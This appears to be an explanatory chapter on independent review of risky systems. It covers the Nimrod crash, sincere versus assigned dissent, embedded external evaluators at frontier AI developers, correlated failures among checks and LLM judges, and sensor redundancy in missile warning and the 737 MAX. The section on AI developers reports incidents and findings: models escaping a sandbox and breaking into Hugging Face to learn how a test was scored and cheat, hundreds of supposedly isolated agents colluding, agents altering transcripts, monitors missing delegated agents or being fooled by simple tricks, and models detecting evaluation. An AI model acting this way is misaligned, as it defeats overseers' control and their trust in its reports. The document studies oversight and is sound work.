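The opposite failure occurred in Britain, where an outside adviser had a suitable title and technical staff but did very little checking. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed and reached a hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, traced the danger to design changes made decades earlier.

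The Ministry of Defence had a good opportunity to find the flaw between 2001 and 2005, when it commissioned a *safety case*, a document that identifies a system's hazards and shows how its operator controls them. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work. A ministry project team supervised it, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. According to the inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was among them. At handover meetings in 2004 BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team later classed the fire risk as "Tolerable".

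QinetiQ was a separate company from both BAE and the ministry, but Sengupta (2009) pointed out in *'Lamentable' failures led to Nimrod crash that killed 14* that it had once been part of the ministry. The inquiry called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". That describes carelessness as much as fear of losing a customer, so paying QinetiQ differently might not have been enough to prevent it.

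Nearly everyone involved also assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, a summary by a safety specialist at Human Factors 101, explains that the task was to demonstrate safety from old documents, not to look for gaps. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech about the inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2013) described a culture that rewarded people for conforming rather than for asking awkward questions. The ministry later set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate its aviation independently, according to Defence Equipment & Support, which buys and maintains the ministry's equipment.

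Several of these problems were visible before the crash to anyone who looked at the paperwork or sat in on the meetings. The same signs would be worrying in a review of an AI system:

- Nobody has written down what the reviewer is supposed to do. QinetiQ never clarified its role.
- The reviewer cannot show that they read the underlying material, or relies on the developer's presentation of it.
- The person who attends the decisive meeting has not been involved before and asks nothing difficult.
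- The reviewer signs while serious items remain open, or accepts "further work required" as an answer.
- The instructions are to confirm that the system is safe, with no request to look for ways in which it might not be.

Before accepting a reviewer's signature, an operator can test for some of these by asking the reviewer to name the most serious unresolved problem and the evidence that would change their mind. QinetiQ's representatives would have struggled to answer because they had not read the reports.

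### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Organisations that worry about too much agreement sometimes appoint a *devil's advocate*, someone whose job is to argue against the group whatever they privately think. This takes little effort and does not require finding a real opponent.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with Keith Brown and John Rogers to compare groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups containing one of three kinds of devil's advocate. Some groups with an advocate knew that person's real opinion, and others did not. The sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking than any of the advocates. In another experiment that year, Nemeth and colleagues found a possible reason. People who listened to an assigned critic tended to think of more arguments for the view they already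 held.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey found something similar in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002). Their experiment differed from Nemeth's but tested the same contrast, on 201 employees and managers in groups of three. People who have made a preliminary choice tend to look for information that supports it. Groups whose members really disagreed did this less, and real disagreement worked better than appointing a devil's advocate.

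These studies measured how people think and search for information in short exercises, so they do not show that sincere dissenters make an organisation's decisions safer over several years. An operator cannot order someone to disagree sincerely, but it can find out what potential reviewers already think. A hospital choosing a panel to review its triage software could include a doctor who argued against buying it, and a frontier developer could invite a researcher who has publicly criticised its safety tests. Such people can be stubborn or wrong, so they should have to support their objections with evidence like everyone else. Colleagues may also resent them, and a sincere dissenter on the operator's staff has more to lose than someone who is only playing a part.

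## Giving outside evaluators access to AI developers

An outside evaluator reviewing a frontier developer's safety work can judge only what the developer lets them see. Until recently, this was usually just the model. Shortly before a release, the developer let a testing organisation use the model over the internet, and the testers tried to make it do something dangerous. These tests show fairly well what a model can do, but almost nothing about how the company itself uses the model, which it may start doing well before the public gets access.

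### What testing from outside misses

Frontier developers use AI *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, to write code, run experiments and help train other models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) points out that these agents may work under fewer safeguards than the models the public uses and have access to the company's most sensitive systems. Developers rely on monitoring software, often another AI model, to read what the agents do and flag anything harmful. They also confine many agents to a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other systems.

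A tester who exchanges messages with the model through an external interface does not interact with the monitors or the sandbox. If the monitors skipped a third of the agents' work, the model would give the tester the same answers.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox during an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on the tests involved, although OpenAI had earlier reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of traffic. That summer, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that models under test had reached other organisations' systems.

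Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives further reasons not to rely on testing the finished model. Apollo, which tests models for covert disobedience, notes that a model could do harm inside the company long before release. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Charnock and colleagues report that during one stage of training OpenAI's o3 model, the share of cases in which its written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2 to over 20 per cent. Worrying behaviour can also appear midway through training and leave no visible trace in the final version.

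### What an embedded assessment adds

In an *embedded assessment*, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually by working in its offices. Other industries have done this for decades. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps staff inside the largest banks. Those inspectors have a legal right to be there, while evaluators at AI companies have so far needed the companies' permission.

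Embedded evaluators can attack the real monitoring system and see whether it detects the attacks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did this at Anthropic in March 2026 and found a labelling flaw that let agents' work escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A developer could build a replica of its systems for remote testers, but the testers would struggle to verify that it matched the original, which changes constantly.

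Working on site can also be safer for the developer. Remote evaluators need passwords or access keys, which attackers can steal. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had taken one of its keys, though the key only gave access to models already available to the public. An evaluator using a company laptop in a company office is less exposed to such theft, but more likely to overhear trade secrets. Developers can respond by restricting what evaluators take away, which interferes less with the work than restricting what they see.

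### Terms to agree beforehand

The agreement should first settle what evaluators can access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and that the developer grant any further request unless it gives a specific reason for refusing. Evaluators need access to systems, staff and documents so that they can use each to find errors in the others. For example, if a policy requires every alert to be reviewed within a day but an engineer says the queue is three weeks long, evaluators can check the alert log. If evaluators publish a list of requests the developer refused, outsiders can tell when access has become too narrow.

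A developer that chooses when to invite evaluators can wait until it expects a good result. A fixed timetable prevents this but gives staff time to prepare. Unannounced visits avoid both problems, though evaluators may need vetting and equipment before they can start. Charnock and colleagues favour a continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents. Evaluators who share an office with the same staff for years may become reluctant to criticise them, so colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review their findings.

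*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, says that, at a minimum, developers should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. These conditions still allow a flat fee from a developer that can hire someone else next time, as Gujarat's plants could. METR avoids this problem by taking no fee, which it can afford because donors committed about $71 million to it in six months. To limit conflicts of interest over future jobs, certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI evaluators could make them harder to recruit, and they are already scarce.

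Evaluators also need legal protection. A developer can offer a *safe harbour*, a contractual promise not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. The contract should leave any whistleblowing rights intact. Developers have legal worries too, because a court can order the release of what an evaluator writes. An American court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The two sides can agree in advance how to respond to such an order.

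The most contentious terms concern publication. An evaluator with *editorial control* decides what the report concludes, while a developer with *redaction rights* can remove material from it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed limiting redactions to material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, so a developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. But "commercially sensitive" could cover almost any serious safety failure, because customers and competitors would be interested in it. Evaluators therefore need the right to say publicly whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Some contracts might also let the developer block publication. Charnock and colleagues suggest that such a clause could encourage companies to take part, but it would also let them hide the worst results.

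### Two engagements compared

METR carried out the first two embedded assessments of frontier developers. The first was at Anthropic, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes the results in a wider study of four developers. The second was at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes this second assessment.

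| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2026 | Late July to mid-August 2026 |
| Effort | One evaluator for three weeks | Three evaluators for six days, over three visits |
| Task | Attack part of the system that monitors internal agents | Explain the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident |
| Scope | A subset of the monitoring systems | Seven agreed questions, one added by OpenAI, about a period OpenAI chose |
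| Payment | METR's standard policy is to take none | None, but about $400,000 of free model use |
| Publication | METR did not need approval for its wider report, which omits some context without marking each cut | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Main result | Several unknown weaknesses in the monitoring | An account of how the agents cooperated and why |
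| Not examined | Whether staff reviewed alerts in time | OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs |

At Anthropic, the evaluator found that the monitors covered only agents running through Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and missed everything those agents delegated to other agents. Anthropic fixed the second gap within 24 hours. Simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors, even when they were given a warning about the attack by the evaluator. As Charnock and colleagues note, METR's account does not mention testing what happens after a monitor raises an alert. It also describes no formal procedure for escalating a weakness that Anthropic declined to fix.

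The OpenAI investigation changed the public understanding of the incident. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the models intended to steal the answers to their test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so they could cheat on tasks that were often impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack fell outside their assigned work but took part anyway.

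METR could not question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down. OpenAI said it had withheld the model from its own researchers too. The evaluators also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request datasets. They received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and the agents had altered some of them. Six days was too short to read them all, so the evaluators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR found that Sol's work was often unreliable. Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the evaluators.

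The agreed scope left out some of the most important questions. In July METR had published a list of what an outside investigation of such an incident should cover. The OpenAI investigation did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Anyone deciding whether to release a similar model would want those answers more than a detailed chronology.

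### Was METR independent?

METR is more financially independent of the companies it reviews than most auditors are. It is less independent in other ways, because OpenAI invited it, supplied its evidence and could decline to invite it again. OpenAI also influenced the text. The private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the models' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased others. METR also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on a draft. The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI made no other redactions important to the conclusions, which readers have to take on trust.

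In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the writer SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks the independence and staff to check Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw.

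METR addressed part of this criticism in a footnote to the OpenAI report. It wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. METR admitted that these concerns affected its judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting the report, but stood by its substantive claims. It also praised OpenAI's openness, with some justification. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. When METR noted in its drafts that the evidence had gaps, OpenAI invited the evaluators back twice and increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300.

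This defence is a good reason to believe what METR reported, much of which embarrassed OpenAI. It is less reassuring about what METR left out or softened, since METR concedes that it had a motive to be gentle. A developer could reduce that motive by promising several years of access and giving up the right to end it over a critical report. A law could go further by making the access compulsory.

### What the law requires

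A company that volunteers for scrutiny takes legal and reputational risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. Legislation can remove this disadvantage, but existing rules require much less than an embedded assessment.

Illinois has the clearest audit duty. Starting in January 2028, its law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. That section requires developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

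Auditing compliance is different from judging safety. If a company promises in its framework to monitor its internal agents, a compliance auditor might confirm that the company has published the framework and that the monitors are running. An evaluator judging safety would try to fool the monitors, as METR did at Anthropic, and might conclude that they offer little protection. A company with modest commitments could therefore pass its audit while running a dangerous system. Compliance is still worth checking, because an auditor can give a fairly definite answer and the developer cannot cancel the audit to avoid a bad result.

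The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a judgement of safety. Developers that sign it agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. But this commitment concerns model evaluations, which outsiders can often do through an interface. A signatory could commission a demanding test of its newest model without letting anyone inspect the monitors it uses on its internal agents.

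California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The summaries give officials information that the public lacks, but the companies write them, and the law does not require audits or any other outside check of the summaries against the companies' systems.

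### What the developers' promises have produced

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk-assessment staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised employee-level access too. The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed only general support.

Anthropic began to carry out its promise within about a month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team has six members, and Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings.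 METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report but no report from the embedded team.

OpenAI has moved more cautiously. In October METR published the results of another exercise with Redwood, in which two evaluators spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot:

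- Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped", but says that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work.
- Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
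- METR intends to carry out two assessments. In the first it will set its own priorities, but only within a single large training run.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought Goodfire's role resembled contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. An evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest.

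Under one of its terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But evaluators talk to staff largely to learn what the documents omit, and the rule makes that information the hardest to publish.

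Neither company's evaluators have much influence over what happens next. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may be of little value if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Apollo proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to try to verify or disprove. At OpenAI, for example, one claim Apollo will examine is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control. If Apollo disproves that claim, outsiders can ask what OpenAI changed as a result.

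Longer engagements should produce at least as many findings as short ones. METR needed only three weeks at each company to find new weaknesses in that company's monitoring. If a resident team publishes nothing comparable in a year, it would be sensible to check which requests the company refused and what it removed from the team's reports before concluding that the company has become much safer.

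## Gathering evidence the AI system does not control

Employee-like access gives evaluators more of a developer's evidence, but most of that evidence still comes from the developer's own systems. People who review decisions about individuals have the same problem. Suppose Aisha's bank passes her mortgage refusal to a careful colleague who had no part in it. The colleague recalculates her debt-to-income ratio from the file, which still includes the car loan she has paid off, and agrees with the system. Even an independent reviewer can't find this mistake by repeating the calculation, because the error is in the file.

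An operator typically gives a reviewer the system's inputs, its scores and its logs, which record what the system did and when. The reviewer can use these to check whether the software followed its own rules, but not whether the inputs were true. If the system writes its own logs, a fault in the system can make the logs wrong too. To catch the error in Aisha's file, someone has to get a letter from the car-loan company, or other evidence that never passed through the bank's database.

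### How often two checks fail together

The value of a second check depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose two checks each miss 5 per cent of errors. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.25 per cent.

In practice failures are usually related, because some cases are hard for everyone and because the checks share data or assumptions. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, *r*. It is 0 if one check's failures reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if the two always fail together. If each check fails with probability *p*, then

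P(both fail) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the number of joint failures expected by chance, and the second is the excess over that. The excess is largest when every failure is a joint one, at *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*). For two equally reliable checks, *r* is the share of that maximum that actually occurs.

If each check misses 5% of errors (*p* = 0.05) and the correlation between their misses is 0.3 (*r* = 0.3), both checks miss about 168 errors in 10,000. The first check alone misses 500. A second check would catch 475 of those if its misses were unrelated to the first's, but with this correlation it catches about 332.

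| Correlation | Joint failures per 10,000 if each check misses 5% | Joint failures per 10,000 if each check misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 73 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 168 | 31 |
| 1 | 500 | 100 |

Correlation increases joint failures by a larger factor when the checks are more accurate. A correlation of 0.3 multiplies joint failures by nearly seven in the middle column and by about 31 in the last one. If an operator improves both checks without separating them, nearly all the remaining joint failures will come from the second term.

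Safety engineers often use a simpler approximation for common-cause failures, called the *beta factor*. They assume that a fixed share, β, of each component's failures comes from causes that disable both components, and that the rest are unrelated. The chance that both fail is then about β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)². With *p* = 0.05 and β = 0.3, this gives 162 in 10,000, close to the 168 above. The first term limits how much duplication can help. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, adding a second component cuts the chance of failure by at most a factor of ten. IEC 61508, the safety standard that grades assessors' independence, includes a scoring sheet for estimating β that gives credit for measures such as separating cables and using different technologies. For sensors, the sheet gives values between 1 and 10 per cent.

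These estimates rest on engineering judgement, partly because very reliable systems fail too rarely for anyone to count joint failures. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 100 million runs. Butler and Finelli, in the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level, and that the other arguments for assuming it are too weak. Most AI systems that make decisions about people fail often enough for operators to test the assumption. If two checks each miss 5 per cent of 1,000 known errors, an operator should see two or three joint misses when the checks' misses are unrelated and about 17 when their correlation is 0.3.

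### Separate programmers, similar mistakes

Having people work separately is one way to seek independence. In *N-version programming*, which dates from 1978, several teams write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method helps most if the separately written programs also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

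Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

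Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of those cases.

Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the mistakes, and students at both universities made the same ones. The most experienced programmer's version also shared several faults with other versions. Some parts of a problem seem to be harder than the rest, and people working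 alone make mistakes in the same places.

The programs were short and students wrote them, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only whether versions fail independently. They had never said that extra versions were useless, only that the gain might be smaller than multiplying the failure probabilities suggests. Likewise, a second reviewer who works from the same file and manual as the first can still be useful, but may add less than an independent one would.

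### When one language model checks another

Cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming, but *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with it again now that language models can write programs cheaply. Operators also use one language model to grade decisions drafted by another, or to monitor another that is working as an agent. Many choose models from different companies, hoping that they make different mistakes.

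Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Some wrong answers are probably tempting to anyone, so shared training may not explain all of the overlap.

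A model that grades another will mark a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. They also simulated a job market using real CVs, in which 20 firms each let a randomly chosen model pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected from random picks. Some of those rejected were presumably weak, but a good applicant whom the models misjudge gains little by trying another firm, which is otherwise a natural way to get a second opinion.

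Adding more models to a panel helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The models' average correlation, *r*, was 0.39. By a standard formula, *k* correlated judges are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and a panel of any size with the same correlation would be equivalent to less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if they had been independent. The panel scored 72.0 per cent, and its best member scored 71.8 per cent. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some answers marked wrong may only have been minority views.

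Mathematical answers are less a matter of opinion. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3 per cent. A group of models can therefore have shared failures that comparing them in pairs does not reveal. However, 17 problems is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would make every model look wrong.

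A vote can also discard a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that 15 models voting together scored 84.3 per cent on a test of Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions. A reviewer would probably have learned more by investigating the disagreements than by counting votes.

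The benefit of choosing a reviewer from a different family of models is less clear. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. They used a version of the formula above that allows the two error rates to differ, and read the models' judgements from their internal activity as well as from their written answers. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of false claims. With another method, joint errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, because the models were wrong often enough that many of their errors coincided by chance. An operator choosing among reviewers like these should put accuracy ahead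 of family. That advice weakens as reviewers improve, because chance then explains fewer of the joint errors.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a simple way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A reviewer asks both models about a claim and its opposite in separate questions, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, each must have made a mistake. The test misses cases where both models answer yes only to the false claim, and a model trained to be consistent mostly makes that kind of error.

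A second model is still worth using, because it can read far more cases than people can and its disagreement is a good reason to look closer. Its agreement is weak evidence unless it has information the first model lacked. A different model reading the same file would probably refuse Aisha too, while a mediocre one with access to the car-loan company's records could find the mistake. A model reviewing code gets more information from running it than from rereading it. A developer that uses one of its models to monitor another should test both on known misbehaviour and publish how often they fail on the same cases, since their separate accuracy figures don't show this.

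### Tracing evidence to its source

A reviewer can look for shared causes of error by tracing each piece of evidence back to the person or device that first recorded it. At a hospital that uses software to rank emergency patients, a nurse who questions a low-priority rating might look at the score, the chart of vital signs and a written summary in the patient's notes. These may not be independent, because the software may have written the summary from the chart, and the chart and the score may both use an oxygen reading from the same fingertip sensor.

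The nurse then needs to ask what could make the score, the chart and the summary all wrong together. Fingertip sensors estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and they can read too high in people with darker skin. If that happened here, all three would make the patient look healthier than he is. Shared causes can also be organisational. Two teams may buy data from the same supplier or, like the Robodebt compliance officers, apply the same mistaken rule.

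A blood sample would settle whether the fingertip sensor's oxygen reading is right, because the laboratory measures oxygen in a different way and the patient's skin colour does not affect the result. A second fingertip sensor would reveal that the first was broken, but it could repeat an error caused by skin colour. Whether a source counts as separate depends on which fault the reviewer is worried about, so naming the fault first helps the reviewer choose a source.

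Separate evidence costs money and takes time, and a blood test also hurts. The hospital might order a blood test only when a patient looks sicker than the score suggests, or when a small change in the oxygen reading would change the priority. The cheapest separate source is often the person affected, who may know that a loan is closed or that a symptom began an hour ago. People can be mistaken or dishonest, so a reviewer should also look for a document from someone with no stake in the decision.

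### Two kinds of missile sensor

Armed forces have had reason for decades to seek separate evidence for missile warnings, because a false alarm could start a nuclear war. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that had to validate such warnings. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the most likely cause as sunlight reflecting off high clouds into the satellite's infrared detector. The satellite viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight out, but near the autumn equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up in a way that let it in.

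The system eventually counted five launches, but one optical illusion could have produced them all, so they were not independent evidence. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles, and he took no action. He was right, and he used knowledge that the satellite system lacked. This safeguard was still fragile, because the same reasoning would have suggested that a false alarm showing a massive attack was real. An American command computer had produced such an alarm in November 1979, after someone mistakenly loaded a training tape of a Soviet attack.

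Forden and colleagues report that the year after the 1983 alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite as a backup, positioned so that at least one would always have a view free of reflections. Both satellites used infrared detectors, so they may have shared other weaknesses, but the new angle dealt with the probable cause of the alarm.

The United States separates its sources further. *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020), a Defense Department guide, describes using two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites, which detect a rocket's heat, and radar, which detects radio waves that bounce off the missile. A sunlit cloud might cause a false satellite detection but would not look like a missile on radar. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) says the American system triggers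 an alert only when at least two different and independent sensor systems detect a threat. Waiting for the second source delays the warning, because ground radar cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon. Soviet planners had added satellites hoping to extend their warning time from about 15 minutes to 30, and waiting for radar would use up much of that gain.

American officers resolved the 1979 alarm by looking at the raw satellite data, which showed no launches. They did the same in 1980 when, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, a failed computer chip made displays show random numbers of missiles. The check worked because both faults lay between the sensors and the screens. It might not have helped Petrov, because the misleading signal in his case probably came from the sensor itself. A reviewer who asks for raw data should therefore check that it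 comes from a point before the suspected fault.

AI could weaken this separation. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine data from several sensors, which could reduce false alarms and confirm real threats faster. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* argues that China's attempts to fuse sensor data undermine the requirement for two sources. Both could be right, because combining sources can make the average judgement more accurate, but a fault in the software that combines them can corrupt the result even when every sensor works. Much depends on whether officers can still see what each sensor detected. Banks and hospitals have the same reason to ask for the separate inputs when a supplier offers one risk score that combines a dozen sources.

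### Deciding in advance what a disagreement means

A second source of evidence helps only if it is compared with the first. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had two sensors for its *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Software called MCAS pushed the nose down when this angle seemed too high, but it read only one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight gave readings about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, one sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight jumped to about 75 degrees while the other showed about 15. That aircraft also crashed, killing 157 people.

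Both aircraft already carried evidence that something was wrong. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error meant the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, before either crash, and planned to correct it in a later update.

American regulators let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 with revised software. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but MCAS can switch off without identifying the faulty one because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it.

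The two sensors are still the same kind, so ice or a repeated maintenance error could affect both. Europe's aviation regulator asked Boeing to add another estimate of the angle, calculated from other instruments. Adding copies of a component does not prevent them all from failing for the same reason. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because the same vibration disabled all three parts of a system with triple backup.

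The comparison is useful because Boeing decided beforehand what the software would do when the sensors disagreed. Knight and Leveson describe similar arrangements, such as Swedish railway signals that turned red when the two programs controlling them gave different results. An operator using AI can write equivalent rules. If a benefit office's software and an employer's records disagree about someone's income, the office can keep paying until a person has resolved the difference. If outside tests contradict a developer's own evidence that a model is safe, the developer can hold the release. It is best to agree on such rules early, because people under pressure to meet a launch date can usually find a reason to distrust the less convenient source.

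The right default depends on which mistake would do more harm. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 rulebook from the US military command responsible for nuclear forces. The rulebook calls for both infrared and radar detection of attacks on North America, since a false alarm could be catastrophic. For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, it favours speed and accepts more false reports because flight times are short. Troops lose little if they take shelter unnecessarily. A hospital might similarly let either of two sources raise a patient's priority but require both before lowering it.

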